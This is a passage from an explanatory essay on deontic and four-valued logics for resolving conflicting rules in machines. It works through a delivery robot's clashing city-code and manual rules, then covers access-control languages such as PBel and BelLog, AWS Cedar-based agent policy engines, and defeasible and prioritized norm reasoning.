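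They make the same point about software. If several test runs of a program for self-driving cars send the vehicle incompatible instructions in the same scenario, the engineer should first point out the inconsistency, even if nobody yet knows how to resolve it. Wright reaches a similar position from Kant's philosophy of law in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*. He argues that a logic for machine agents should expose conflicting legal duties, not work around them, so that people can qualify the rules that produce them.

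The objection is a little unfair to the 2016 system, which has separate operators for the two kinds of neutrality. A program can use them to tell whether an action is unregulated or in dispute. But if it checks only whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, it gets the same results for moving onto the road as for sounding the horn.

Glavaničová and Pascucci keep the four values and the four-valued table for combined actions. They change which statements are true of an action whose value is *both*:

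| Statement about the action | 2016 four-valued system | 2020 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is obligatory | false | true |
| It is forbidden | false | true |
| It is permitted | true | false |
| It is neutral | true | false |

In the last column, an action can be obligatory without being permitted, which looks odd. In all three of the 2016 systems, whatever is obligatory is permitted. The 2020 system drops that principle, which is another form of axiom D, so it can represent an obligation conflict without contradiction. "Moving is obligatory" and "moving is forbidden" are two separate statements, both true. The system never derives that moving is both obligatory and not obligatory, so there is no contradiction to cause explosion.

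The choice between the two columns affects what a robot does. Suppose its controller checks whether each option is permitted. With the 2016 answers, moving and staying are both permitted, so the controller may pick either without detecting the conflict. With the 2020 answers, neither is permitted, and if the controller has no instruction for that case and simply stops, it in effect follows the manual over the conflicting rule. The second failure is easier to find in testing, which modestly favors the 2020 reading.

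Glavaničová and Pascucci accept the neutral view for some purposes, because they think it can guide agents who face conflicts that nobody can resolve and keeps agents from being blamed when they could not have done better. Their own view is for people who want to criticise and improve the norms.

### A faulty axiom

Kulicki and Trypuz also give axioms for their systems, which let people derive results without consulting the tables. Glavaničová and Pascucci report that axiom 30 of the four-valued system does not hold in those tables, and that Glavaničová published an easy correction in a 2017 review. Under this axiom, a combination of actions A and B, in that order, has the value *both* only if A or B already has that value, or if A is obligatory and B is forbidden. The axiom omits the case where A is forbidden and B is obligatory.

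This looks like a slip of the pen, but it has drastic consequences:

1. Suppose A is forbidden and B is obligatory.
2. By another of the axioms, combining them gives the value *both*, and the order of combination makes no difference.
3. By axiom 30, A has the value *both*, or B does, or A is obligatory and B is forbidden.
4. The remaining axioms exclude each of these, because A is forbidden and not obligatory, B is obligatory, and an action with the value *both* counts as neither.

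The supposition in line 1 is therefore impossible. Since "A is forbidden" is short for "the opposite of A is obligatory", we can take B to be the opposite of A, and it follows that nothing is ever forbidden. Nothing is ever obligatory either, because a duty to do something is a prohibition on its opposite. A theorem prover loaded with the printed axioms could derive that the robot has no duties, but a program that reads statuses directly from the table is unaffected. Adding the missing case to axiom 30 makes the axiom agree with the table.

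### Letting a ranking decide

The larger change in the 2020 system is that every status belongs to a source. For example, moving can be "obligatory under the city code" and "forbidden under the manual", rather than simply "obligatory". Two sources can be merged into one that has its own statuses.

Glavaničová and Pascucci distinguish conflicts between sources from conflicts within a single source. If the city code and the manual disagree, the robot can at least follow one of them, and a preference between the two documents resolves the conflict. If a single source both requires and forbids an action, nobody can follow it, so someone has to revise the source or give it a rule for handling its internal conflicts. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid harming either its passengers or some pedestrians.

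When two sources have no ranking, merging pools their marks as before. Antigone's case is an example, because the dilemma assumes that nobody can compare Creon's edict with divine law. Burying her brother therefore remains both obligatory and forbidden under the combined source. When one source ranks above the other, the action takes the status it has under the higher source.

If the operator ranks the city code above the manual, the fire crew's order is no longer a problem. Moving is obligatory and staying is forbidden. But the same ranking applies to every other action, including those that the city code does not regulate:

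| Action | City code (higher) | Manual (lower) | Merged status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving onto the road, after an order | obligatory | forbidden | obligatory |
| Moving onto the road, with no order | neither | forbidden | neither |
| Unlocking the compartment | neither | forbidden | neither |
| Using the cycle path | neither | forbidden | neither |

When no fire engine is in sight, the robot may now drive on the road and leave its compartment open. The manual prohibits both, but the higher-ranked city code has no rule on either, so the manual's prohibitions no longer apply. Under one of the system's axioms, the combined source always requires exactly what the higher source requires, so ranking two documents has the same effect as deleting the lower one.

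An operator is unlikely to want a ranking to do that. The obvious fix is to let the higher source decide only when both sources require or forbid the action, and otherwise to use the status from whichever source does. The compartment then has to stay locked, and the robot keeps off the road until a crew orders it there. But the cycle path becomes forbidden, although the higher source expressly permits it. This happens because the value *neither* covers both express permission and silence, which a ranking needs to treat differently.

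A second difficulty arises with three or more documents. The ranking orders single sources, and Glavaničová and Pascucci do not say how a combined source inherits a rank. Suppose that the city code outranks the manual, the privacy annex has no rank relative to either, and combined sources have no rank. After the crew's order, merging the city code with the manual first makes moving obligatory, and adding the annex changes nothing because it has no rule about the road. Merging the manual with the annex first produces a combined source that forbids moving. The city code does not outrank that source, so the final status is *both*. The result therefore depends on the order of merging, which is the associativity problem that four values were supposed to solve. An operator could avoid it by ranking every combination or by consulting the original documents each time.

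The ranking also prevents a lower source from resolving a contradiction in a higher one. If the city code both required and forbade moving, the merged status would be *both*, even if the manual clearly required or forbade it.

### The fire crew's order in all four systems

If we consider only R1 and R2 and set aside the compartment, each of the robot's two options is required by one rule and forbidden by the other. After the order, the city code requires moving and forbids staying, and the manual does the reverse.

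| System | Moving onto the road | Staying off it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | forbidden | forbidden |
| Optimistic | obligatory | obligatory |
| In dubio quodlibet, four values | both, so permitted | both, so permitted |
| 2020 system, no ranking | both, so obligatory and forbidden | both, so obligatory and forbidden |
| 2020 system, city code ranked higher | obligatory | forbidden |
| 2020 system, manual ranked higher | forbidden | obligatory |

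In the first four rows, moving and staying always have the same status. The city requires moving and forbids staying, and the manufacturer does the reverse, so any table that treats the two sources alike must give both options the same status. Breaking the tie requires something outside the table, which in the last two rows is the ranking.

The tables can also handle more documents. If the fire service's regulations also require moving, the first four rows stay the same, because merging a status with itself changes nothing. In this respect the tables are more robust than the deletion measure of Arieli and colleagues, under which a manufacturer could change the result by splitting one rule into two. But the tables also leave out real differences in support, so ten independent safety rules against staying put would count for no more than one.

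An operator who wants the robot to make way for fire engines therefore has to specify, before a fire happens, that the city code prevails. A much simpler program could then apply that decision to this pair of rules. The four values add a way to find the pairs for which nobody has yet decided which rule prevails.

### The Deontic Machine

In *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, Kulicki and Trypuz (2019) propose a formal model called the Deontic Machine to help autonomous vehicles resolve typical and atypical moral and legal situations. It combines many-valued deontic logic with W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, in which stronger reasons can override a duty. One manoeuvre can fall under several descriptions, such as "keeping to the lane" and "endangering a cyclist". Each description gives the manoeuvre a provisional status, and the model merges these statuses into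 an overall judgement.

According to Glavaničová and Pascucci, the paper discusses at length the conflicts that a self-driving car may face and includes an implementation in the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers queries by searching for proofs. Small tables suit Prolog because each entry can be a single fact. A user could enter the status that each norm gives to braking and to swerving, then query the merged status of each. Kulicki and Trypuz chose a notation that omits sources because it is simpler and closer to the usual language of deontic action logic. As a result, a merged status alone does not show which documents produced it.

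The Deontic Machine is a model for controlling or assessing a car's behaviour, and the paper's abstract mentions no trial in a vehicle or a simulator. A working Prolog program is evidence that a computer can calculate the judgements, but it doesn't show whether they are good ones. Kulicki and Trypuz left that question open in 2016, when they said that someone still had to compare their three views with the way people assess actions in ethics, law and psychology. A car would also have to recognise which descriptions apply to a manoeuvre in time to choose a different one. The merging tables cannot check those descriptions, so if the perception software misses the cyclist, swerving may come out as permitted in all of the systems.

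## How do rule engines turn "both" into a decision?

Access control is the most developed engineering use of Belnap's four values. An access-control system decides whether someone may read a file, change a record or send data through a network, and it has to answer every request even when its rules conflict. *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, by Bruns and Huth, presents PBel, a language for writing policies that answer each request with grant, deny, conflict or unspecified. These answers are Belnap's values true, false, both and neither, applied to the statement that the request is allowed. The delivery robot could use such a policy if its controller submitted each action as a request before carrying it out.

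### Joining policies and replacing answers

The smallest PBel policy has one condition and one answer. For example, "Grant if the request is to use the cycle path" grants that request and leaves every other request unspecified rather than denying it.

Larger policies combine the answers of smaller ones. The operators ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⊕ work as they do on Belnap's values. Joining two policies with ⊕ combines their marks, so grant ⊕ deny is conflict, and any answer joined with unspecified stays the same.

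A separate operator then turns a conflict into a decision. The policy p[conflict ↦ q] gives p's answer unless that answer is conflict, in which case it gives q's. Bruns and Huth compare it to an exception handler in a program. They build it from simpler operators:

p[conflict ↦ q] = p ⊗ (−(p ⊗ ¬p) ⊕ q)

Here ⊗ keeps only the marks that both answers have, and − swaps conflict and unspecified but leaves grant and deny alone. The formula works as follows:

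1. Suppose p is conflict. Then p ⊗ ¬p is also conflict, and − turns it into unspecified. Joining that to q gives q, and conflict ⊗ q is q.
2. Suppose p is anything else. Then p ⊗ ¬p is unspecified, and − turns it into conflict. Joining q changes nothing, and p ⊗ conflict is p.

A matching operator, p[unspecified ↦ q], uses q only where p has no answer. Bruns and Huth shorten it to p > q because it gives p priority over q.

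Some languages use a single operator both to join policies and to replace conflicts with a decision, which makes both steps harder to follow. In the access-control language SPL, "unspecified OR deny" is deny, unlike in the usual three-valued logics. Bruns and Huth show that SPL's AND joins two policies and then treats conflict as denial, while its OR does the same but treats conflict as a grant.

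The order in which an engine joins policies and applies defaults can change its decision. In an example that Bruns and Huth discuss, a city wants one policy for its two libraries. The first library lets the public use its coatroom. The second has no coatroom, so its policy leaves the request unspecified. If each library first replaces its unspecified answers with deny, joining grant and deny produces a conflict, and a cautious city denies the request. If the city joins the policies first and then applies its default, the answer is grant, which is the sensible result. For the same reason, a privacy annex with no rule about cycle paths should not block their use merely because its author prefers cautious defaults.

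### The cycle path under three defaults

In PBel, R6 becomes the city's policy, "grant if the request is to use the cycle path", and R7 becomes the manual's, "deny if the request is to use the cycle path". The manual's policy also denies requests to unlock the compartment, because of R3. J is the join of the two policies, and H is a policy that contains a human operator's answers. H grants a request if the operator has approved it and denies it if the operator has refused it.

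| Policy | Use the cycle path | Unlock the compartment | Sound the horn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City code | grant | unspecified | unspecified |
| Manual | deny | deny | unspecified |
| J, the two joined | conflict | deny | unspecified |
| Deny on conflict: J[conflict ↦ deny] | deny | deny | unspecified |
| Grant on conflict: J[conflict ↦ grant] | grant | deny | unspecified |
| Referral: J[conflict ↦ H] | the operator's answer | deny | unspecified |

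Referring a conflict to the operator requires a further default, because H is unspecified until the operator replies. The policy J[conflict ↦ (H > deny)] keeps the robot off the cycle path until then and leaves the horn for a separate decision. Bruns and Huth describe a reusable pattern that passes both conflicts and unspecified requests to a second policy. If H were that policy, the operator would also receive questions about the horn.

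The priority operator also solves the problem with ranked sources in Glavaničová and Pascucci's system, where express permission and the absence of a rule have the same value. PBel gives them different values, so "city code > manual" grants use of the cycle path and still denies unlocking the compartment.

### When refusal is also a breach

PBel's answers concern what a system may do, but several of the robot's rules concern what it must do. A designer can express these duties by also treating an omission as a request. R4 requires video, so it denies a request to leave the camera off. Under R5 there is no duty to record, so R5 grants that request. The direct contradiction between R4 and R5 then appears as a conflict.

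After a fire crew's order, R1 and R2 conflict on two requests. R1 grants a request to move onto the road and denies a request to stay off it, and R2 does the reverse. Deny-on-conflict refuses both requests and grant-on-conflict allows both, much as the pessimistic and optimistic merging tables would.

In practice a controller might only submit requests to move. Deny-on-conflict would then keep the robot on the pavement without checking whether staying there was allowed. Denial is a sensible default for files, since refusing to open one usually does little harm and someone can reverse it later, but it is a poor default when another rule requires the action. A designer can write a different replacement for "both" for each kind of request, and PBel makes that choice visible in the policy.

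### Finding conflicts before deployment

PBel can check a policy against every possible request before anyone uses it. It translates the policy into two formulas of classical logic. One is true when the policy's answer includes a grant, and the other is true when it includes a denial. The policy can produce a conflict if both formulas can be true at once, and a gap if both can be false at once.

For the robot, let m mean that the request is to move onto the road, c that it is to use the cycle path and u that it is to unlock the compartment. As before, e means that an emergency crew has ordered the robot onto the road. Joining R1, R2, R3, R6 and R7 gives these conditions:

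1. The answer includes a grant when (m ∧ e) ∨ c is true.
2. The answer includes a denial when m ∨ c ∨ u is true.
3. Both are true when (m ∧ e) ∨ c is true, so the policy has a conflict about the cycle path and another about moving onto the road after an order.
4. Both are false when m, c and u are all false, as they are for the horn.

A program called a SAT solver can search for such cases automatically and return one as a counterexample. Because PBel's check covers every value of e, the solver would find the conflict between R1 and R2 in the workshop, which a consistency check in SDL would miss.

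Some counterexamples describe requests that cannot occur. Bruns and Huth consider a file server that grants reading and denies writing. The solver reports a conflict for a request that is both a read and a write. If the server never receives such a request, the policy author can add that fact as an assumption and run the check again.

A university's firewall policy provides another case. It has six rules in order of priority, and the first applicable rule decides, so no conflicts arise at run time. Joining the rules with ⊕ instead of > shows which conflicts the ordering had settled. For example, rule 5 allows packets from trusted machines and rule 6 blocks incoming packets, so they conflict on incoming packets from trusted machines. The ordering settles this conflict as the policy's author intended. The check also finds that no rule covers invalid outgoing packets.

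Policy writers who do not want to run checks can use a restricted part of PBel whose grammar guarantees that every policy either grants or denies each request. The decision can still be a bad one, since a policy that resolves every conflict by granting the request also meets this guarantee.

### From a table of decisions to a policy

PBel is functionally complete, meaning its operators can express every possible way of combining answers, such as a majority vote among three policies. But a policy author may still not know how to write the formula for a particular combination.

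Crampton and Williams address this problem in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017). In classical logic, anyone can turn a truth table into a formula by writing one clause for each true row and joining the clauses with "or". A policy language is canonically complete if it has a similar routine. Each row of a decision table becomes a *selection operator*, which returns the chosen answer for that row's inputs and "unspecified" for all other inputs. The policy author then joins these operators with ⊕.

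Belnap's logic is provably not canonically complete, and therefore neither is PBel. The standard form allows only ⊕, ⊗ and operators that act on a single answer, of which Belnap's logic has only ¬. All three return unspecified when every input is unspecified, so no formula in the standard form can produce a decision in that case, although policy authors often need one.

A policy author can still get the desired policy in PBel, but has to work out a suitable formula. Crampton and Williams say this is non-trivial for "only one applicable", for example, which uses a policy's answer if no other policy applies and otherwise reports a conflict.

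Their replacement is a four-valued version of PTaCL, an existing policy language. It has three operators: ⊗; −, which swaps conflict and unspecified; and a new operator that changes unspecified to deny, deny to grant, grant to conflict, and conflict to unspecified. Combinations of the last two, with repeats allowed, can rearrange the four answers in any way.

This is enough to build every selection operator. For example, an author may want unspecified to become deny and every other value to become unspecified. The author can use three rearrangements that each turn unspecified into deny. The first also turns deny into unspecified, the second turns grant into unspecified, and the third turns conflict into unspecified. The author then combines the three results with ⊗. If the input is unspecified, all three results are deny, so the combination is deny. For any other input, at least one result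 is unspecified, so the combination is unspecified.

Crampton and Williams wrote a program, in fewer than 150 lines of Python, that automatically turns a decision table into a policy. PBel is "incomplete" in that it lacks a uniform recipe for combining the answers of sub-policies, but this matters less than the word suggests. PBel's replacement operator can turn silence into a decision, even though the standard form does not allow it. Bruns and Huth also give a recipe for turning a finite table of requests and answers into a policy.

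Tables can also make forgotten rows hard to notice. A full table for three sub-policies has 64 rows, and the example in Crampton and Williams's paper fills in five. Every missing row returns "unspecified". If the system later denies unspecified requests by default, the refusal looks the same whether the author forgot the row or left it out deliberately.

### Delegation and rules that refer to themselves

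PBel combines a fixed set of policies, but people can delegate authority. A city might let the fire service decide who counts as an emergency crew, and the fire service might hand that decision to a commander. Tsankov, Marinovic and colleagues designed the language BelLog for such cases (*Decentralized Composite Access Control*, 2014). It adds Belnap's four values to Datalog, a rule language for querying databases.

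The main example is a computing grid that stores files for research projects. Ann, a project leader, has access to her project's files. One of her rules lets anyone with access to a file give access to someone else. The rule refers to itself, since whether Dave has access may depend on whether Fred has it, which may depend on Ann. Delegation chains can therefore have any length, which PBel cannot express.

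The grid's administrator joins the leaders' policies with ⊕. If they conflict, the system should grant the request only if it comes from a project leader. If no policy applies, it should grant the request only for public files. BelLog can express this with the same kind of replacement operators as PBel:

(leaders' joined policies)[conflict ↦ requester is a leader][unspecified ↦ file is public]

Tsankov and colleagues show a flaw in this policy. Suppose the leaders disagree about Fred's request for a public file, and the system does not know whether Fred is a leader. The first replacement changes the conflict to unspecified, because that is the value of "Fred is a leader". The second replacement then handles the request as if no leader had a policy on it, and grants access because the file is public. Fred gets access despite the leaders' disagreement, even though he may not be a leader. A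 check for leftover conflicts would miss this because the final answer is an ordinary grant. Tsankov and colleagues therefore let policy authors ask more specific questions, such as whether the policy denies non-leaders whenever the leaders disagree.

Another trap in BelLog is that one rule with a conflict and another with no answer can together produce a clear grant. When several rules reach a conclusion about the same request, BelLog combines their answers with ∨, and "both" ∨ "neither" is "true", as with the robot's duties to record video or sound its horn.

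In BelLog, an author can instead combine the answers with ⊕, and one such rule can cover every project leader, including those who join later. But a rule that uses ⊕ in this way cannot refer to itself, so the author has to put any recursion in a different rule, such as one that determines which folders contain which others, and then combine the decisions separately.

### Conflicts about facts

The flaw in the grid policy arose from a missing fact about Fred. Rule engines often mix such problems with disagreements between rules, though the two need different remedies. If the robot's microphone reports a fire crew's order and its camera shows no crew, the robot can look again. That won't resolve the disagreement between R6 and R7, because both documents are already clear.

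XACML, an industry standard for access control, shows how easily engineers can confuse an evaluation error with a problem in the rules. It has several combining rules, including "deny overrides", "permit overrides" and "first applicable". According to Crampton and Williams, it also uses the value "indeterminate" both to report an error during evaluation and to report that two or more policies apply when the author wanted only one. A person who sees "indeterminate" cannot tell from that value alone whether to repair a sensor or a rule.

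Crampton and Williams keep conflict for disagreements between policies and handle errors separately. If the system cannot tell whether a rule applies, it works out the answer both ways and returns the set of possible answers. Suppose the robot asks to move onto the road but cannot establish whether a crew has ordered it there:

1. The city code grants the request if there is an order and is unspecified if there is none, so its possible answers are grant and unspecified.
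2. The manual denies the request in either case.
3. Joining them gives conflict or deny.
4. Under deny-on-conflict, both possibilities become deny. Under "city code > manual", the possible answers are grant and deny.

Under deny-on-conflict, the missing fact doesn't change the decision, so the robot need not look for the crew. If the city code takes priority, the decision depends on that fact. The set of answers therefore shows when more sensing is worthwhile.

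Other languages apply four values to the facts themselves. In 4QL, which Jan Małuszyński and Andrzej Szałas designed, a rule can conclude either that a statement is true or that it is false. If one rule concludes that a crew is present and another that none is, the crew's presence is inconsistent. If no rule reaches either conclusion, it is unknown. Further rules can test for these values, so a programmer could make the robot slow down and turn its camera whenever the crew's presence is inconsistent or unknown. As in PBel, one step records the conflict and a separate rule determines the response.

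ACTLOG, by Barbara Dunin-Kęplicz, Szałas and Łukasz Białek, extends this approach to actions. An action changes a robot's beliefs, and the robot can act even when those beliefs are incomplete or contradictory. Majkić's *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) also proposes Belnap's values for a robot's knowledge, with every basic fact unknown until the robot learns otherwise.

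4QL and ACTLOG suit the disagreement between the microphone and the camera, but neither has an operator for obligation. To represent R1 and R2, a programmer must treat "the robot must move" as a fact and connect it to "the robot must not move" by hand.

### Engines that only allow or deny

Current policy engines for AI agents take a simpler approach. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a platform for running agents called Bedrock AgentCore. Its policy engine checks each call an agent makes to an outside tool, such as a program that issues refunds. The rules can be written in a language called Cedar, in which each rule either permits or forbids. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the decision is DENY if any matching rule forbids the call or if no rule matches. The decision is ALLOW if at least one rule permits the call and none forbids it.

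In PBel's terms, the engine joins all the rules and then replaces both conflict and unspecified with deny. PBel has an operator for exactly this, written p↓. The robot's rules would give these results, with R4's duty to record video entered as a permission:

| Matching rules | PBel's joined answer | Cedar's decision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit only | grant | ALLOW | record video |
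| Forbid only | deny | DENY | unlock the compartment |
| Permit and forbid | conflict | DENY | use the cycle path |
| None | unspecified | DENY | sound the horn |

This design always produces a decision, and the order of the rules doesn't affect it. A forgotten rule can only make the agent too cautious, unless it was a prohibition. But a rule author cannot tell from DENY alone whether the rules clearly prohibit the call, contradict each other or don't mention it.

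In an example from AWS, the stated requirement is that a user called John can process refunds of $500 or less, but the sample rule permits only refunds of less than $500. A refund of exactly $500 matches no rule, so the engine would deny it, and the denial would look the same as an intended one.

The design also means that if the operator enters R6 and R7 in Cedar, the city's permission can never override the manual's prohibition. To let the robot onto the cycle path, someone would have to edit R7 and keep R6 to permit the request. AWS notes that an "unless" exception in a prohibition stops the prohibition from applying but does not grant permission.

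Logs can restore some of the lost information. According to HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, AgentCore records decisions with their context, so a reviewer can see why it blocked a call. AWS also offers a sandbox for agents called Strands Box. In an example from Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), an agent may post three messages in ten minutes. If it tries to post a fourth, the sandbox refuses and names the rule, so the agent knows to wait. A refusal made because no rule matched has no rule to name. When a prohibition did match, naming it explains the refusal, but the record reveals a conflict only if it also lists the permission that the prohibition overrode.

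AWS has since added a check that authors can use before deployment. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service that uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. This resembles PBel's approach of searching for conflicts in advance, but the engine that enforces the finished policies still only allows or denies calls.

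This arrangement is arguably better when the rules have a single author, because many of the conflicts are deliberate. The usual way to write an exception in Cedar is to permit something in general and forbid it in a particular case. Every such exception would count as a conflict in PBel, just as rules 5 and 6 of the university's firewall do, and an engine that reported all of them at run time would make the few that matter hard to find. But when a city writes the permission and a manufacturer writes the prohibition, they may not have intended exceptions to each other's rules, and the combined policy should record who decided that the prohibition wins.

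AWS's newer policy language, Dogwood, keeps the same model. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and that Dogwood adds conditions about an agent's earlier actions in the same session. Google's alternative uses a language model instead of formal rules. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) reports that the model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language, then allows or denies it. It logs its rationale, which could mention a conflict, but Google warns that its verdicts may vary.

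All these engines produce a decision only when an agent proposes an action. If the robot never proposes to move onto the road, none of them will decide anything about R1, and the fire engine will continue to wait.

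## Would ranking or repairing the rules work better?

The operator could settle the delivery robot's road conflict before any fire breaks out by adding one line that ranks R1 above R2. The robot would then move onto the road when a crew ordered it to, and nobody would have to give up disjunctive syllogism or learn a four-valued logic. Lawyers have ranked rules for centuries. *Lex superior* favors the rule from the higher authority, *lex posterior* the later rule, and *lex specialis* the more specific one. When ranking fails, a court or legislature can rewrite the rules. Both ranking and rewriting have formal versions designed for machines.

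### Letting one rule defeat another

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*. A person ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The duty holds by default, and a change in circumstances can defeat it.

Defeasible deontic logic treats norms in this way. Its rules have the form "if this condition holds, then normally this act is obligatory", and a superiority relation states which of two clashing rules is stronger. The logic concludes that an act is obligatory if it passes two tests:

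1. Some rule whose condition holds requires the act.
2. Every rule against the act either has a condition that does not hold or loses to a stronger rule that requires the act and whose condition holds.

For R1 and R2 this gives the following results:

| Situation | Must the robot move? | Must it stay off the road? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No order | no | yes |
| Order, no ranking | no | no |
| Order, R1 stronger | yes | no |
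| Order, R2 stronger | no | yes |

The superiority relation compares individual rules, so ranking R1 above R2 has no effect on the locked compartment. This is better than ranking whole sources, which in Glavaničová and Pascucci's system cancelled the manual's other prohibitions. The operator could put the city's rule first on the road and the manual's first on the cycle path.

Traffic law suits this logic because much of it consists of general rules with exceptions. A typical code forbids drivers from crossing a continuous centre line but lets them cross it to get around an obstruction. An engineer can encode both rules as written and rank the second above the first, without rewriting the prohibition each time the code adds an exception.

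But the ranking only covers clashes that somebody has foreseen. Wright imagines a law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. Then a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. If nobody has ranked the two laws, defeasible deontic logic derives neither a duty to stop nor a duty to drive on. An automated car that acted only on its derived duties would ignore the stop sign.

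### Consistent duties from conflicting norms

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo defend withholding a conclusion in this way in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*. They separate norms from the obligations and permissions that norms generate when they apply. A norm connects a condition to a legal effect, and may also specify what happens if someone breaks it. Two norms in one code can have opposite effects without inconsistency, but nothing may be both obligatory and forbidden, or both forbidden and expressly permitted. If nobody knows which of two clashing norms is stronger, nobody knows which obligation holds, so a prudent reasoner derives neither.

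This view lets a designer reason about the resulting duties without treating contradictions specially. It also helps with permissions that offer a choice. Suppose the city lets robots use the cycle path or the bus lane, and a stronger norm forbids the cycle path. Under one of Governatori and Rotolo's axioms, the robot then has an express permission to use the bus lane. Their own example is a dinner where etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. If "you may eat or talk" always implied both permissions separately, a guest who is eating would be both permitted and forbidden to talk.

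But the second level can't distinguish a conflict from a gap. After an unranked order, the robot has no derived duty to move or to stay, just as it has no duty to sound its horn or keep it silent. If the designer adds the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed, the robot may either move or stay in the fire engine case. Both norms remain at the first level, so a program could go back and find the clash, but it would need a record of which rules opposed each other. That record would hold much the same information as Belnap's two marks.

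### Keeping as many rules as possible

Input/output logic, which Arieli and colleagues used for their deletion measure, offers another way to reason around a conflict. Without further restrictions, conflicting norms can produce a contradictory output, so the constrained version looks for sets of norms that work together:

1. Take the norms and the current facts.
2. Find every maximal set of norms with a consistent output, meaning that adding any other norm to the set would make its output inconsistent.
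3. Accept as duties whatever all of these sets produce.

After the crew's order, R1 and R2 cannot both be kept. One maximal set contains R1 and the other contains R2, and both include R3, R4 and R7. Both sets produce the duties to lock the compartment, record video and keep off the cycle path. Their results differ only about the road, so the method draws no conclusion about it.

This cautious method sometimes derives more than defeasible deontic logic does. Suppose a robot must notify its dispatcher whenever it has a duty to leave the pavement or a duty to stay off the road during an emergency. In the versions of input/output logic that let one norm's output trigger another, each maximal set produces the duty to notify. Defeasible deontic logic doesn't derive this duty, because it derives neither of the duties that would trigger it. The cautious answer is more useful here, since a dispatcher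 would want to know about the problem whichever duty prevails.

As with the deletion measure, the result can depend on how the drafter divided the text into norms. Suppose the manual combined R2 and R3 into one norm, "stay off the road and keep the compartment locked". The maximal set that contains the city's order would have to omit this whole norm, so the cautious method would no longer derive a duty to lock the compartment, although nobody had disputed that duty. Splitting compound norms before loading them prevents this.

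Piazza and Sabatini reject the cautious approach for norms because it rules out viable obligations too early. They prefer a credulous approach, which accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent set supports it. Under this approach, the robot's rules support both a duty to move and a duty to stay off the road, each from a different set. The robot has to keep track of which set it is using, or it will combine conclusions from different sets.

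Their proofs help with this by attaching conditions to each step. A Jewish rule, for example, has men wear tefillin (small leather boxes that contain scripture) when they pray, except at night. The exception becomes a note that the proof step is valid only if "it is night-time" does not follow from the premises. An engineer could attach "no emergency crew has given an order" to R2 in the same way. The notes resemble the conditions in an adaptive proof, except that the rule's author writes the notes.

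### One ranking, three answers

A complete ranking of the norms might seem to remove the need for any of these choices. The philosopher Jörg Hansen's prioritized triangle shows that it does not. The triangle consists of three norms, and any two of them can stand together. In a version for the robot, from the highest rank to the lowest:

- City code: if the robot has to wait at the kerb, it must flash its lights.
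- Manual: the robot must not flash its lights.
- Dispatcher: the robot must wait at the kerb.

One method always applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds. No duty to wait exists yet, so the city's norm has no effect, and the method applies the manual's ban and then the dispatcher's instruction. That instruction triggers the city's norm, but the ban is already in place and blocks the city's norm.

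A second method looks for an outcome that the ranking would support once all of that outcome's duties are in place. If the robot has to wait, the city's norm applies and outranks the manual's, so the robot must flash its lights. Defeasible deontic logic gives the same answer, because nothing opposes the duty to wait and the city's rule then defeats the manual's.

A third method chooses which norms to keep before applying any of them, starting with the highest-ranked. It keeps the city's norm and the manual's, since a robot with no duty to wait can comply with both. It then drops the dispatcher's instruction because it would make the other two conflict.

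| Method | Wait at the kerb? | Lights | Norm that loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply whatever is already triggered, highest first | required | flashing forbidden | city code |
| Find an outcome that the ranking supports | required | flashing required | manual |
| Choose a compatible set of norms, highest first | no duty | flashing forbidden | dispatcher |

Each method sacrifices a different norm, and each is defensible. The first result looks the worst, because the robot breaks the highest-ranked norm to obey two lower ones. The choice between the other two depends on whether the city only wants waiting robots to be visible or also wants to prevent robots from waiting in the dark, which a ranking does not specify. An operator who gives the same ranked rules to two suppliers could therefore get robots that behave differently, even if neither has a bug.

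### Letting the latest instruction win

People who give a machine a series of instructions seldom rank them, but the machine can record when each one arrived. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* uses the order of arrival, and it separates what a person has said from what the machine may infer the person wants. In its calculus, a duty carries over to more general acts, so if you must help cook, you must cook. A prohibition carries over to more specific acts, so if you may not cook vegetables, you may not cook peppers.

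This removes some apparent conflicts. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, since you can cook something else. The paper argues that neither rule has to override the other, and it calls *lex specialis*, the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, a red herring. When two instructions do conflict, the later one prevails. If someone first bans cooking vegetables and later tells you to help cook them, helping becomes an exception to the ban. If the ban comes second, it cancels the duty to help.

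The argument about *lex specialis* is convincing for acts but less so for conditions. R1 and R2 concern the same act, but R1 applies only after an emergency crew's order. If the manufacturer issues the manual after the city code, R2 prevails under the calculus even when a crew has given an order. This conflicts with the legal maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. A manufacturer could unintentionally cancel the city's emergency rule by reissuing an unchanged manual.

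*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) extends this work to planning. In its opening example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether Karli would currently permit the act.

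The designer chooses a default for acts that Karli has not mentioned. Under the prohibitive default, which suits private information, an act is impermissible unless the agent can prove that she permits it. A later prohibition that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels that permission. A narrower prohibition creates an exception whether it comes before or after the permission. If Karli allows the agent to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the agent must keep them from him whichever instruction she gave first. A narrower permission creates an exception to a prohibition only if the permission comes later.

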